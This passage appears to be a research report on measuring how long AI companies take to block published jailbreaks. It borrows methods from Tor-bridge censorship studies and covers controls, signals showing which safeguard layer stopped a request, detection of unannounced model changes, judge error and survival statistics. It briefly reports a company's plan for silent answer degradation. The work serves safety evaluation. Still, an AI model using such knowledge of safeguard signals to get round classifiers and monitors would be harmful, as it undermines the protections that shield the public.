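The plain request matters because companies sometimes loosen their safeguards. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026, while still restricting subjects such as virology and toxicology. Some biology questions that needed a jailbreak in July may not have needed one by mid-August. If the team tested the questions only with the jailbreak, it would count answers to those questions as successful attacks. The MLCommons benchmark avoids this error by testing requests both with and without the jailbreak.

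The proxy researchers made a similar check in Kazakhstan. They had rented a connection through a commercial service and worried that it might not be subject to ordinary censorship, so they confirmed that it blocked at least some websites, including Tumblr. If the forbidden site had opened normally, they would have learned little about the censor from a working bridge.

The unpublished variant shows how far a fix extends, but not whether publication caused it. Companies improve their safeguards continually, so a jailbreak could stop working a week after its preprint because of a project that began months earlier. To check for this, the team also needs unpublished jailbreaks that use unrelated techniques. If these stop working on the same day as the published one, the company has probably strengthened its safeguards in general.

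A snapshot helps distinguish a model update from a new safeguard around the model. If the jailbreak fails on the default version but still works on the snapshot, a model update is the likely cause. If it fails on both, the company has probably changed something outside the model. This control isn't always available. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-5.6 Cyber*, for example, lists only one undated name for the model.

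An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run. A copy on the team's own machines changes only if the team changes it. If the jailbreak's success rate falls on that copy too, something is wrong with the test.

The copy should be large enough to follow the jailbreak's instructions. In tests of 11 attacks on 12 models, *JailMeter* found that smaller models sometimes gave less harmful help because they couldn't follow complicated ones.

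Renting access to an open-weight model would be a poorer control, because the hosting company could replace it with an altered or cheaper version. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, check for this by comparing the hosted model with a genuine local copy. They designed the test queries to be hard to recognise, so that a dishonest host couldn't send only those queries to the genuine model.

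### Which layer stopped the jailbreak?

A firewall's blocking showed up as a failed connection, with few further clues. AI companies often give more information.

| What stopped the jailbreak | Sign on Anthropic's models | Sign on OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| The model's refusal training | An ordinary answer that declines in words | An ordinary answer that declines in words |
| A classifier | The stop reason "refusal", usually with a category such as "cyber" or "bio" | A delayed answer, no answer or an error |
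| Fallback to another model | The name of the model that answered, with a notice in the app | A notice in Codex, the company's coding tool |
| An account restriction | Harmless requests fail too | An error such as "identifier blocked", on harmless requests too |

Anthropic's stop reason "refusal" is confusingly named, because it means that a classifier intervened. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the API returns it in a successful response rather than an error, sometimes after the model has written part of an answer. A script can read the stop reason instead of interpreting the response's wording. Amazon's page on the Claude models it hosts, *Anthropic*, describes the same signal, as does Microsoft for its hosted version of Fable 5.

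One label can cover several internal steps. For example, Anthropic describes a newer system in which a lightweight check reads the model's internal activity and passes suspicious conversations to a stronger classifier. An outsider can tell when a jailbreak was first blocked, but not which of the two steps the company changed.

In Claude apps, a blocked request to a Fable model often goes automatically to an older Opus model. The user sees a notice, and the response names the model that wrote it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. The team would need to start a new conversation for every probe, or it could test Opus by mistake.

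The main series of tests should run with fallback off, which is the default on the API. With fallback on, Anthropic's system can send requests straight to the weaker model for about an hour after their conversation has fallen back. Repeated copies of the same prompt might therefore never reach Fable, even if Anthropic removed the block in the meantime.

A smaller series with fallback on would show whether users can still get the refused help from the weaker model. Outside evaluators also had to decide whether to count fallback answers when they tested Fable 5's general abilities. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI published one set of scores that included answers from Opus 4.8 and another that counted every refusal as a failure. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored about 93% with fallback and 56% without it. A jailbreak team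 should likewise publish both how often the named model gave the refused help and how often any model did.

Some signals appear only in certain software. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, evaluators had to search a separate log to see which model had answered. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page about its GPT-5.3-Codex model, reported that only the latest test version of its command-line tool showed users when the company had rerouted a request, and that other software would follow within days. The team should record the software version with each result.

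OpenAI's error code "cyber_policy" can be ambiguous. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* gives this code for requests from customers whose access the company has temporarily revoked. Customers with an agreement that OpenAI won't retain their data can also get it when the company blocks a single request. Sending a harmless request immediately afterwards would usually distinguish the two, since it should fail with the same code only if OpenAI has restricted the account.

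A slow response is weaker evidence. OpenAI sometimes holds back an answer while it runs further checks, then releases it or stops the request before any text appears. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says such a check doesn't by itself mean the user has broken a rule. Busy servers can also cause delays, so the team should compare the jailbreak's response times with those of harmless requests sent at about the same time.

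All of this depends on companies showing when they intervene. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, Anthropic announced at launch that Fable 5 would give subtly worse answers to people who seemed to be developing competing AI models, without telling them when it did so. After strong criticism, the company switched to a visible fallback the next evening.

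A company could also use hidden degradation against jailbreaks. The model would give wrong or incomplete help, without a refusal or a label. A judge might catch this by checking the content of the response, but not by checking only whether the model agreed to the request.

### Apps, APIs and cloud resellers

A jailbreak can work through one access route and fail through another, even when both offer a model under the same name. Similarly, some bridges were reachable from one Chinese network but not from another.

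Anthropic released a new biology classifier on its own apps and API on 6 August 2026, and listed Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's services as still to follow. That update allowed more requests, but a fix for a jailbreak could roll out just as unevenly. A single lag for "Claude" would then be misleading, because attackers could keep using the jailbreak on whichever service received the fix last.

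The routes are not always independent. Anthropic runs one service, Claude Platform on AWS, for customers who pay through Amazon, and may process their requests in its main cloud. If a jailbreak fails both there and on Anthropic's own API, the two failures hardly count as separate observations. But Anthropic listed this service among those that had yet to get the August update, so the team can't assume that it always matches the API.

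Resellers can also add their own safeguards. Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes a filter for images of child sexual abuse that is separate from Anthropic's. That filter shouldn't affect a text-only jailbreak test. Microsoft's filters for the OpenAI models it hosts are more relevant because customers can configure them. Two customers could therefore get different results from the same prompt on the same day, so the team should record every setting.

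Those filters also allow a measurement that the other routes don't, because Microsoft can report separately whether a filter detected an attack in the user's prompt and whether it blocked the prompt. A team could set the filter to report attacks without blocking them, then record when the filter first detects a new jailbreak. This would show when Microsoft began detecting the jailbreak, whether or not the model still answers it, but not when OpenAI recognised it.

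Apps are the hardest route to test consistently. Anthropic's classifiers process memories, search results and connected files as well as the latest message, and any of these could trigger a block. OpenAI applies different cybersecurity safeguards in Codex than in its API. The team can still track each route over time, but if a jailbreak works 60% of the time in an app and 80% through an API, they can't conclude that the app is better protected.

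Every route needs at least two accounts, one of which sends only harmless requests. In their plan, Fifield and colleagues thought the most likely error was to conclude that a censor had blocked a bridge when it had blocked the machine running the test. A restricted account would cause the same error here. If harmless requests fail on the account that sends jailbreaks but succeed on the other, the team should mark the results as missing rather than as suppression.

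### How often to test

The proxy researchers could attempt a connection every 20 minutes because each attempt cost almost nothing. Each jailbreak test needs several attempts, a judge and controls, and every response from a leading model costs money. But weekly tests would be too infrequent. Anthropic says it can often fix a vulnerability in 1–10 days, and weekly tests could easily make a one-day fix and a six-day fix look the same.

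Making one attempt every two hours instead of twelve at noon can show roughly when a sudden change happened, without increasing the number of attempts. It might also show whether fixes tend to arrive during the company's office hours, as the firewall's did. How many attempts the team needs depends on the jailbreak's success rate and the size of the change it wants to detect.

Testing should continue for months after the jailbreak first fails, because it may start working again, as some blocked bridges did. After suppression, the team could test only once a week, but run a full round whenever the company announces a new version or safeguard.

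### Noticing changes that nobody announces

Companies also change models without announcing it, and an outsider can detect some of these changes cheaply. For Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, the test consisted of sending a model the letter "x" and asking for one token in reply. Some APIs also return log probabilities, numbers that show how likely the model considered each possible token. These fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared averages from two sets of responses:

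S = (1/*n*) × Σ |*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*|

Here *aᵢ* is the average log probability of token *i* in the earlier set, *bᵢ* is its average in the later set, and *n* is the number of tokens. A large S means the model's token probabilities have shifted. To judge whether a difference could be due to chance, the researchers shuffled the responses between the two sets many times and counted how often the shuffled sets differed by at least as much as the original sets.

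They then monitored 189 API endpoints (each is one model as offered by one provider) hourly for more than four months, comparing 24 responses with the next 24. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, and none on the 19 endpoints run by OpenAI. No provider confirmed a particular change. Two said they couldn't share details, and two didn't reply. At the prices the researchers used, hourly monitoring would cost about 14 cents a year per endpoint.

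Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned log probabilities. Providers can also make the method more expensive. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the text of the reply. It uses "border inputs", for which two first tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely. At the model's lowest randomness setting, most inputs produce the same first token every time, but a border input can produce either of the two. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, and one of the tokens then stops appearing in the replies.

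To find border inputs, the researchers sent each random text three times and kept those that produced different replies. On most commercial APIs this took fewer than 1,500 requests. They tried the method on 131 endpoints and found border inputs easily on most of them. Monitoring cost about a thirtieth as much as with earlier text-only methods.

Either method could run every hour and trigger a full round of jailbreak tests when it detects a change. Neither can distinguish between a jailbreak fix, a change to the model's instructions and a move to different hardware. Both would also probably miss a new classifier, because a classifier that lets the letter "x" through doesn't change the reply. OpenAI's record of no detected changes therefore doesn't show that its safeguards stayed the same.

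If a jailbreak stops working while the model's replies to "x" stay the same, the company has more likely changed a classifier than the model.

The team can look for classifier changes more directly with harmless questions that the classifiers come close to blocking. The day after Fable 5 launched, a journalist at Understanding AI asked it "What is protein?" and the request fell back to Opus 4.8. A day later, Fable 5 answered normally. Anthropic also publishes examples of cybersecurity work that its classifiers aren't meant to block, such as debugging and analysing logs. Sending the same hundred questions of this kind every day would probably have shown the classifiers becoming stricter about code in July 2026 and more permissive about biology in August.

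### Three patterns of results

Suppose a jailbreak works 80% of the time before publication and then suddenly stops working. The invented figures below show three possible results for the controls afterwards. For harmless requests, the figure is the share the model answered.

| Test | Before | Pattern A | Pattern B | Pattern C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published jailbreak, default version | 80% | 4% | 3% | 0% |
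| Published jailbreak, snapshot | 80% | 5% | 3% | 0% |
| Unpublished variant | 76% | 74% | 6% | 0% |
| Unrelated unpublished jailbreak | 70% | 71% | 69% | 0% |
| Harmless request in the same format | 98% | 8% | 93% | 0% |
| Ordinary greeting | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Published jailbreak, open-weight model | 85% | 84% | 86% | 85% |

In pattern A, the company has blocked the published wording but not the technique, so the lag for the exact wording has ended while the lag for the technique continues. The harmless request in the same format now fails too, so the block probably responds to the text around the request rather than the request itself. A company that only matches text patterns would produce this result.

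In pattern B, the unpublished variant fails too, which suggests that the fix covers the technique itself. The harmless request still works, so the new safeguard can evidently distinguish harmful uses of the format from harmless ones. Because the snapshot fails at the same time, the cause is more likely a classifier than a new model version. The unrelated jailbreak still works, so the company probably didn't strengthen its safeguards in general. This pattern is the strongest evidence that the company responded to this particular technique, though it could have learned of the technique from its own traffic rather than from the publication.

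In pattern C, even the greeting fails, while the open-weight model behaves as before. The team's script is therefore working, but either its account is blocked or the service is down, and the second account would show which. Neither counts as suppression, so the team should leave a gap in the data until access returns.

Real results will be less tidy. The variants' average success rate might fall from 76% to 40% if a classifier catches some wordings and misses others. The team should then report the rate for each variant, because the average would not show which wordings still work reliably.

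### Where is the company looking?

Lags alone don't show where a company learns about jailbreaks. Fifield and colleagues proposed testing where censors learn about Tor bridges by putting some bridges only in Tor Browser's stable releases and others only in its experimental ones. If a censor blocked only one group, it was probably watching only that kind of release. The researchers also planned to compare countries, since two censors that blocked the same bridges at the same time would probably share a source.

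For jailbreaks, the team could prepare several variants that work about equally well. It would randomly choose one to report privately, one to include in a preprint, one to put in a code repository, one to post on a forum and one to keep unpublished. If the forum variant fails after two days and the others keep working for a month, the company is probably watching that forum. If two companies block the preprint variant on the same afternoon, they may have received the same warning.

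This works best on a company that blocks only exact wordings. A better defender would generate other variants from the first one it saw, as Peng and colleagues did, so all the team's variants would stop working at the same time. The team could then tell how quickly the company fixed the jailbreak, but not where the warning came from.

Using a different technique for each channel would avoid that problem, but a jailbreak posted on a forum might then outlast one in a preprint only because it is harder to block. For these differences to average out, the team would need to assign dozens of techniques to channels at random, and few groups will have that many working, unpublished jailbreaks available.

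People also copy prompts between channels. A prompt from a code repository may be on X by the evening, and after that the team can't tell which source the company used. The team might have only a few hours in which it could trace a fix to one channel, and most fixes are likely to take much longer. It would have to search for copies regularly and record when each variant first appeared outside its assigned channel.

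Posting a working jailbreak to see who notices also gives it to anyone who wants to misuse it, so a safer experiment would use only jailbreaks whose finders already intend to publish them. The preprint, code and social media posts would appear a week apart, in random order. If a company repeatedly reacted after the code appeared, whether the code came first or last, it would probably be watching code repositories.

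## How is a lag calculated from noisy tests?

Fifield and Tsai could usually tell from a single test whether a Tor bridge was blocked, although the blocking occasionally lapsed. But a jailbreak with a 60% success rate fails 40% of the time even when the company has changed nothing. Researchers therefore have to estimate its success rate from repeated attempts and use those estimates to decide when the company blocked it.

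*The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often models switch between refusing and complying when given the same harmful prompt again. The average flip rate was 7.8% even at the lowest randomness setting, and 19.4% at a higher one. Testing each prompt only once misclassified 7.6% of prompts.

### How large a fall counts?

Halving a jailbreak's success rate gives little protection against a persistent attacker. Suppose a jailbreak works 60% of the time before publication. A 50% fall would leave it working 30% of the time, and a 90% fall would leave it working 6% of the time. An attacker who makes five independent tries has a 99% chance of at least one success before the fix, 83% after a 50% fall, and 27% after a 90% fall.

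A test can find a success rate of zero even when a model sometimes answers harmful requests. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, a small open-weight model, without any jailbreak. With one answer per request, none succeeded. With 100 answers per request, an automated judge found at least one success for half of the requests. The share was 42% in an informal check by hand.

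A 90% fall is a better definition of safety than a 50% fall, but harder to detect. With 20 tests a day, a team could raise an alarm for a 50% fall when six or fewer succeed. For a 90% fall, the limit would be one success, because 6% of 20 is 1.2. The table gives the chance of an alarm on a single day under each rule.

| True success rate that day | Alarm at 6 or fewer | Alarm at 1 or fewer |
|---|---|---|
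| 60% (no change) | 0.65% | About 1 in 3 million |
| 30% (a 50% fall) | 61% | 0.8% |
| 10% (an 83% fall) | 99.8% | 39% |
| 6% (a 90% fall) | Over 99.9% | 66% |

The strict rule almost never raises a false alarm, but it misses a real 90% fall on one day in three. A team could instead use the looser rule to find when the rate fell, then combine several days of later tests to measure how far it fell, and report the two results separately. If 12 of the next 200 attempts succeed, the true success rate is probably between about 3.5% and 10%.

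A fix is harder to detect if the jailbreak rarely worked to begin with. If a jailbreak works 10% of the time and is tested 20 times a day, none of the tests will succeed on about 12% of days, even without a fix.

Censorship researchers have faced the same problem. Vecna and Goldberg (2026), in *Troll Patrol*, tried to detect Belarus's blocking of Tor bridges in February 2021 from the daily count of Belarusian users that each bridge reported. Their most sensitive rule flagged a bridge whenever its count fell from one day to the next. It correctly identified 5 blocked bridges and raised 995 false alarms. The blocked bridges had so few users in Belarus that a day with none was normal.

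### Fifty-eight false alarms

Take a fall from 60% to 10%, with 20 tests a day and an alarm at six or fewer successes. If the tests are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of an alarm is

P(6 or fewer) = Σ C(20, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 0 to 6

Here C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the 20 tests succeed. The formula gives a 0.65% daily chance of a false alarm (*p* = 0.6) and a 99.8% chance of catching the fall on a given day (*p* = 0.1).

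Those look like excellent odds, but a real study would apply the rule thousands of times. If a team follows 50 jailbreaks for 180 days and no company blocks any of them, the expected number of false alarms is

50 × 180 × 0.00647 ≈ 58

The team would record more blocks than there are jailbreaks. Requiring an alarm on two consecutive days reduces the number sharply:

50 × 179 × 0.00647² ≈ 0.4

After a real fall, the first two days would both trigger the alarm 99.5% of the time.

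*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) describes this as the usual trade-off in monitoring, where a stricter alarm gives fewer false positives but takes longer to react. The delay was a serious problem for Vecna and Goldberg because users with a blocked bridge need a new one quickly. It matters much less for measuring a lag, because the team can wait for the second day, or even the seventh, and then record the first day of the run as the date of suppression.

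The figure of 0.4 is correct only if false alarms on different days are independent. A fault in the judge or a temporary restriction on the team's account could last overnight and cause false alarms on both days. If one false alarm raised the chance of another the next day from 0.65% to 20%, the expected number of false two-day alarms would be about 12. The controls would catch some of these problems, but not all.

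A company might also try a stricter classifier for a weekend and then remove it. The alarm would be correct, since the jailbreak did stop working, but few people would call that a fix. Requiring the jailbreak to stay blocked for a week would exclude most such trials.

The choice of requests also affects false alarms. The calculation assumes the team draws 20 requests at random from a long list each day. If the team instead repeats the same 20, and the jailbreak always works on 12 of them and never on the other 8, the daily count will be exactly 12 until something changes. Most requests would be less predictable, but a fixed set still makes the count steadier. However, the same 20 requests may represent the jailbreak poorly.

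### What an imperfect judge does to the rate

So far the count of successes has been correct. In practice the judge will miss some real successes and count some failures as successes. Its sensitivity is the share of real successes that it recognises, and its false-positive rate is the share of failures that it wrongly counts. The measured rate is then

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

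With 90% sensitivity and 5% false positives, a true rate of 10% appears as

0.90 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.135, or 13.5%

A true success rate of 60% appears as 56%. The judge therefore makes the jailbreak look weaker than it is before the fix and stronger than it is afterward. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) explain why in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. When the true rate is low, most answers are failures, and the judge has many chances to mistake one for a success. When the rate is high, missed successes outweigh these false positives. For this judge, the two errors cancel at a true rate of one third.

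These errors also make false alarms more likely. If the calculation starts from a measured 56%, the daily chance of a false alarm rises from 0.65% to 1.7%, and the expected number of false two-day alarms over the whole study rises from 0.4 to about 2.6.

The effect on a 90% threshold is worse. The measured rate would have to fall from 56% to 5.6%, but false positives alone produce 5% even when the jailbreak never works. The true rate would have to drop below about 0.7% before the team recorded suppression, so a company could fix the jailbreak almost completely and still appear to miss the threshold.

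If the team knows the judge's error rates, it can reverse the distortion:

corrected rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

For a measured 13.5%, this gives (0.135 − 0.05) ÷ 0.85, which is the true 10%. The team has to estimate the two error rates by having people label a sample of answers, and uncertainty in those estimates makes the corrected rate more uncertain. In one example from Lee and colleagues, with a much less accurate judge, it took about 200 labelled answers to get a confidence interval less than 10 percentage points wide, however many answers the judge scored.

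The example judge's error rates are realistic. In a check of 100 answers for *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, a GPT-4 judge missed 13.2% of real successes and counted 4.8% of failures as successes. The most accurate judge in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) had a false-positive rate of 5.8% on one of the paper's two test sets. Timm and colleagues used a judge with a false-positive rate of only 2.3%, but it missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks. With that judge, a true success rate of 60% would come out as about 47%, while a true rate of 10% would be almost unchanged.

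It also missed more successful attacks in biology (33%) than in cybersecurity (11%). The same true success rate would therefore look lower in biology than in cybersecurity, but comparing biology results with earlier biology results would still be reasonable.

Crude judges can be badly wrong. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. A check that only looked for refusal phrases counted 96.0% of cases as successes, while a model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were counted 2.7%. The researchers read 50 answers from one model and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

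*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives the most pessimistic result. It compared four judges with 6,642 human labels and found that the judges did little better than chance. However, the labels covered only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right, so the result doesn't mean that judges are wrong about half of all answers. It suggests that a reported success should be checked again, especially when a jailbreak appears to start working again after a fix.

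Correcting the rate works only if the judge has the same error rates before and after an update. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction can create a false difference between two models if the judge is more accurate on one than the other. An updated model might give long, cautious answers that the judge mistakes for help. If this raised false positives from 5% to 15%, a true rate of 10% would appear as 22.5%. Correcting that figure with the old error rates would give about 21%, and a team with a 20% threshold would conclude that the jailbreak still worked. People should therefore label some answers by hand from before and after every apparent change.

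### When the exact date is missing

Even with a perfect judge, testing shows only that a jailbreak stopped working sometime between two tests. If it works on Monday and fails on Thursday, with no tests in between, the company blocked it within those three days. Statisticians call this an interval-censored observation. If the jailbreak still works at the last test, the observation is right-censored.

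Long intervals between tests can distort the results considerably. Suppose six jailbreaks had the same lags as the proxies in China's first six blocks of new bridges (2, 6, 7, 10, 18 and 35 days), but were tested only every two weeks, as in the 2024 experiment on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The first four would fail the test on day 14, the fifth would fail on day 28 and the sixth on day 42. Using the date of the first failed test would give an average lag of 21 days, although the true average is 13. Using the middle of each interval would give 14, but the median could still lie anywhere in the first two weeks. Daily tests would nearly eliminate the problem.

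### Counting the attacks that nobody blocked

Right-censored observations need a different method. The usual one is the Kaplan-Meier estimator, which calculates the share of jailbreaks still working after *t* days:

S(*t*) = Π (1 − *dᵢ*/*nᵢ*), over every day *i* up to *t* on which a block occurred

Here *dᵢ* is the number of jailbreaks blocked on day *i*, and *nᵢ* is the number still working and under test just before. Π means the terms are multiplied together.

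For the six proxy lags alone, the estimate simply falls in steps of one sixth. Half of the proxies are left after day 7 and a third after day 10, so the median is the midpoint, 8.5 days. The mean is 13 days.

Adding two invented attacks that still work when testing ends on day 60 brings the number under test at the start to eight. One stops working on day 2, which leaves 7/8, or 87.5%, still working. On day 6, one of the remaining seven stops working, so the share becomes 7/8 × 6/7, or 75%. The last column of the table shows the shares if the team permanently loses access to one of the two added attacks on day 8.

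| After day | Six proxy lags | With two attacks unblocked at day 60 | With tests of one of the two ending on day 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83% | 88% | 88% |
| 6 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 7 | 50% | 63% | 63% |
| 10 | 33% | 50% | 47% |
| 18 | 17% | 38% | 31% |
| 35 | 0% | 25% | 16% |

With both attacks followed to day 60, the median rises from 8.5 days to 14, halfway between days 10 and 18. In the last column, the attack that the team lost on day 8 counts as working until then and drops out of the calculation afterwards, so the team doesn't need to guess what happened to it later.

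Because two of the lags have no end, the team can no longer calculate an ordinary mean. It can instead calculate a restricted mean, which is the average number of days that an attack worked within the first 60. The restricted mean is 13 days for the six original lags and 24.75 days with the two additions.

If the team left out the two unblocked attacks, it would report the original median of 8.5 days and make the company look much faster than it was. The error grows with the number of attacks left out. A company that blocked only 6 of 50 jailbreaks would get the same median if those six lags were the same.

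The estimator assumes that attacks the team stops testing are as likely to be blocked as the others. A company may violate this assumption by banning an account because it has noticed a jailbreak and is about to block it. Treating such cases as ordinary censored observations would make the company look slower than it is.

Six lags also leave the true median very uncertain. If the lags were independent and the censor's behaviour stayed the same, there would be about a 97% chance that the true median lies between the shortest and longest, 2 and 35 days. The interval misses only if all six lags fall on the same side of the true median, which has a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%.

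### Survival of the safeguard or of the attack

Other researchers have already applied survival analysis, the branch of statistics that includes this estimator, to jailbreaks, but they measured something other than how long companies take to block them. Topol (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, sent each of 60 harmful prompts to three small models up to ten times, without changing the wording, and used the number of attempts until the model complied as the survival time.

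After ten attempts, 48% of the prompts had not worked on Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini, compared with 90% on Llama 3.2 and 93% on Qwen 3. High survival in Topol's study means that the safeguard held, whereas in a study of lag it would mean that the jailbreak kept working.

The study also shows how easily unfinished observations are left out. Topol reports a median of two attempts for Llama 3.2, although 90% of the prompts had failed ten times. The median over all 60 prompts would be more than ten attempts, so the reported figure evidently covers only the six that worked.

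For Phi-3 Mini, the chance of a first success fell as attempts continued, and Topol suggests that the safeguards weaken during the early attempts. A simpler explanation is that the easiest prompts work first, leaving the harder ones for later attempts. This would produce the same falling curve even if the model's resistance to each prompt never changed. The judge's labels also add uncertainty, since they differed from human labels in 17.1% of 749 test cases.

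Two related studies also measure effort rather than time. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) predicts how many answers a model will give to a prompt before one is unsafe. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) counts how many different strategies an attacker tries before one works, and summarises the results with a version of the restricted mean.

### Negative lags and jailbreaks that return

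Survival analysis normally measures time from publication onward, so it can't handle a negative lag, where the block came before publication. Fifield and colleagues found that the firewall first blocked their last two batches of bridges 27 and 55 days before release. Including these with the six positive lags would give a mean of −0.5 days. That mean would be misleading, because the censor was days or weeks late six times and then changed its methods.

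Replacing negative lags with zeros would hide how early the blocks came, and removing them would make the defender look slower. It is clearer to first report the share of jailbreaks that had stopped working before publication, then calculate the survival curve for those that still worked on publication day.

A jailbreak may also return after a later update. Suppose a company blocks one on day 10, a new model lets it through on day 40, and the company blocks it again on day 55. The lag to the first block, 10 days, measures the company's initial response. The public was exposed for longer, because the jailbreak worked for 25 of the first 60 days.

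### When the company retires the model

Sometimes a company retires a model while a jailbreak still works on it. The company can then no longer block the jailbreak on that model, so retirement is a competing event, one that prevents the event of interest from happening. Treating retirement as ordinary censoring can give a misleading estimate of the lag.

Suppose a team tests ten jailbreaks. The company blocks four by day 20, on day 30 retires the model that three others work on, and blocks the last three on day 50. If the team treats the three retirements as censored, only three jailbreaks remain under test on day 50. When those are blocked, the Kaplan-Meier estimate of the share still working falls to zero, as if the company had blocked all ten jailbreaks, although it blocked only seven.

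The estimate of zero describes what would have happened if the company had kept the old model and treated the remaining three jailbreaks like the others. To describe what actually happened, the team should report the shares of jailbreaks that were blocked, were still working and outlasted the model. On day 60 these would be 70%, 0% and 30%. The team should also test the last group on the replacement model, because a jailbreak that works there is still a danger to the public.

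### One update can stop many jailbreaks

All of these calculations produce overconfident estimates if they count each jailbreak as separate evidence when one update stopped several. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen and colleagues found that prompts from the major jailbreak communities worked about equally well on the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 but stopped working on the November version. That version refused even to answer 1 + 1 when one of these prompts accompanied the question. The researchers suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreak prompts. If so, a single decision by OpenAI stopped many jailbreaks at once.

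In the proxy data, the firewall blocked 19 new bridges on the first six dates. If we count each bridge separately, the median lag falls from 8.5 days to 7, mostly because one quick block included six bridges. The sample also looks three times as large, although the censor acted only six times.

When calculating uncertainty, a team can group jailbreaks that stop working at the same time and treat each group as one observation. Monitoring for unannounced changes, as Chauvin and colleagues did, would help identify some of these groups.

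## Where does the comparison with national censorship fail?

National firewalls and AI safeguards differ most in who controls the updates and who is trying to get past them. An AI company runs its own service and can change it for every user at once, whereas a national filter runs on many networks. Most of the people a national filter stops are trying to reach harmless sites, such as search engines or newspapers. Either difference could make a method designed for firewalls misleading when applied to a model.

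### One company, many copies

National filters vary between countries and sometimes within them. Fares and colleagues describe Russian filtering equipment that sits directly in the path of users' traffic and can slow or temporarily cut off one user's connection to one server. Many users behind China's firewall share internet addresses, which makes them harder to tell apart. Within China, one default bridge seemed blocked from the main test site while Tor's estimates showed a burst of Chinese users reaching it.

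A hosted model, which runs on the company's servers, depends much less on the user's network than national censorship does. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026, everyone lost access to it on the same evening.

The contrast is smaller than it looks, because China's blocks also came in batches, mostly at the same times at both Chinese test sites. AI companies are also not alone in making silent changes, since China's censors don't announce which bridges they have blocked.

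The main difference is that a bridge runs the same software before and after the firewall blocks it, whereas a jailbreak works against a particular model, which the company may replace next month for reasons unrelated to jailbreaks.

Central control also covers only the company's own service, since updates can reach cloud resellers later. Customers who choose an older snapshot keep that model's refusal training for as long as the company offers the snapshot.

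Companies cannot push updates to the open-weight models that people run on their own machines. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) reports a search of 16,106 listings on three underground forums for uncensored models, which answer requests that ordinary models refuse. The search found 32 relevant listings, of which 62.5% advertised applications built on such models. The count is probably too low, because the search relied on the models' names and would have missed sellers who don't name the models they use.

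A jailbreak for one of these private copies never stops working, so its lag has no end. Researchers can reasonably limit a study to hosted models, but they should say that the results cover only those. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that find and fix software flaws, estimates that open-weight models reach closed models' scores on security benchmarks only about eight months later.

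### What central control does to the measurement

Jailbreak tests are easier to run in one respect. Because each AI company controls its blocking centrally, a team can run most of its tests from one office, though it still has to test each access route and version separately. Researchers studying proxy blocking needed test machines inside each country, and even two sites in China were too few to describe the whole country.

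The savings in test sites come with a loss of information, because one update can stop dozens of jailbreaks. Statisticians use a simple formula to estimate how many independent observations a grouped sample is worth:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of jailbreaks, *m* is the number that each update stops, and *ρ* is the correlation between lags that end with the same update. Suppose a company stops 40 jailbreaks with five updates that each stop eight. The 40 lags carry as much information as about nine independent lags if *ρ* is 0.5, and only as much as five if *ρ* is 1. Adding more jailbreaks would barely help, so the team would have to wait for more updates.

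Lags from different companies may not be independent. Zhu, Shi and colleagues recorded 65 antivirus engines' daily verdicts on 14,423 files for more than a year (*Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*). Some groups of engines were so strongly correlated that the researchers advised against treating them as independent. AI companies that receive the same report or read the same preprint could also respond at about the same time, and we would then learn little more from three nearly identical lags than from one.

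Model releases cause a worse problem. Suppose a company releases a new model every 60 days, each new model happens to resist every earlier jailbreak, and nobody at the company reads jailbreak reports. Jailbreaks published at random times would last from 0 to 60 days, with an average lag of 30 days, so the company would look moderately responsive even though it had not responded to any reports.

A team could detect this by comparing each lag with the number of days from the jailbreak's publication to the next model release. In the invented example, the two numbers are always equal. If a company fixed jailbreaks between releases, many of its lags would be shorter than the time to the next release.

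Releases mattered in the proxy experiments too, because each new Tor Browser release revealed proxy addresses. Tor's developers chose the release dates and told the researchers about some bridges in advance. With jailbreaks, the AI company chooses when to release a model, and an outside team usually finds out on the same day as everyone else.

### Phishing lists, a closer match

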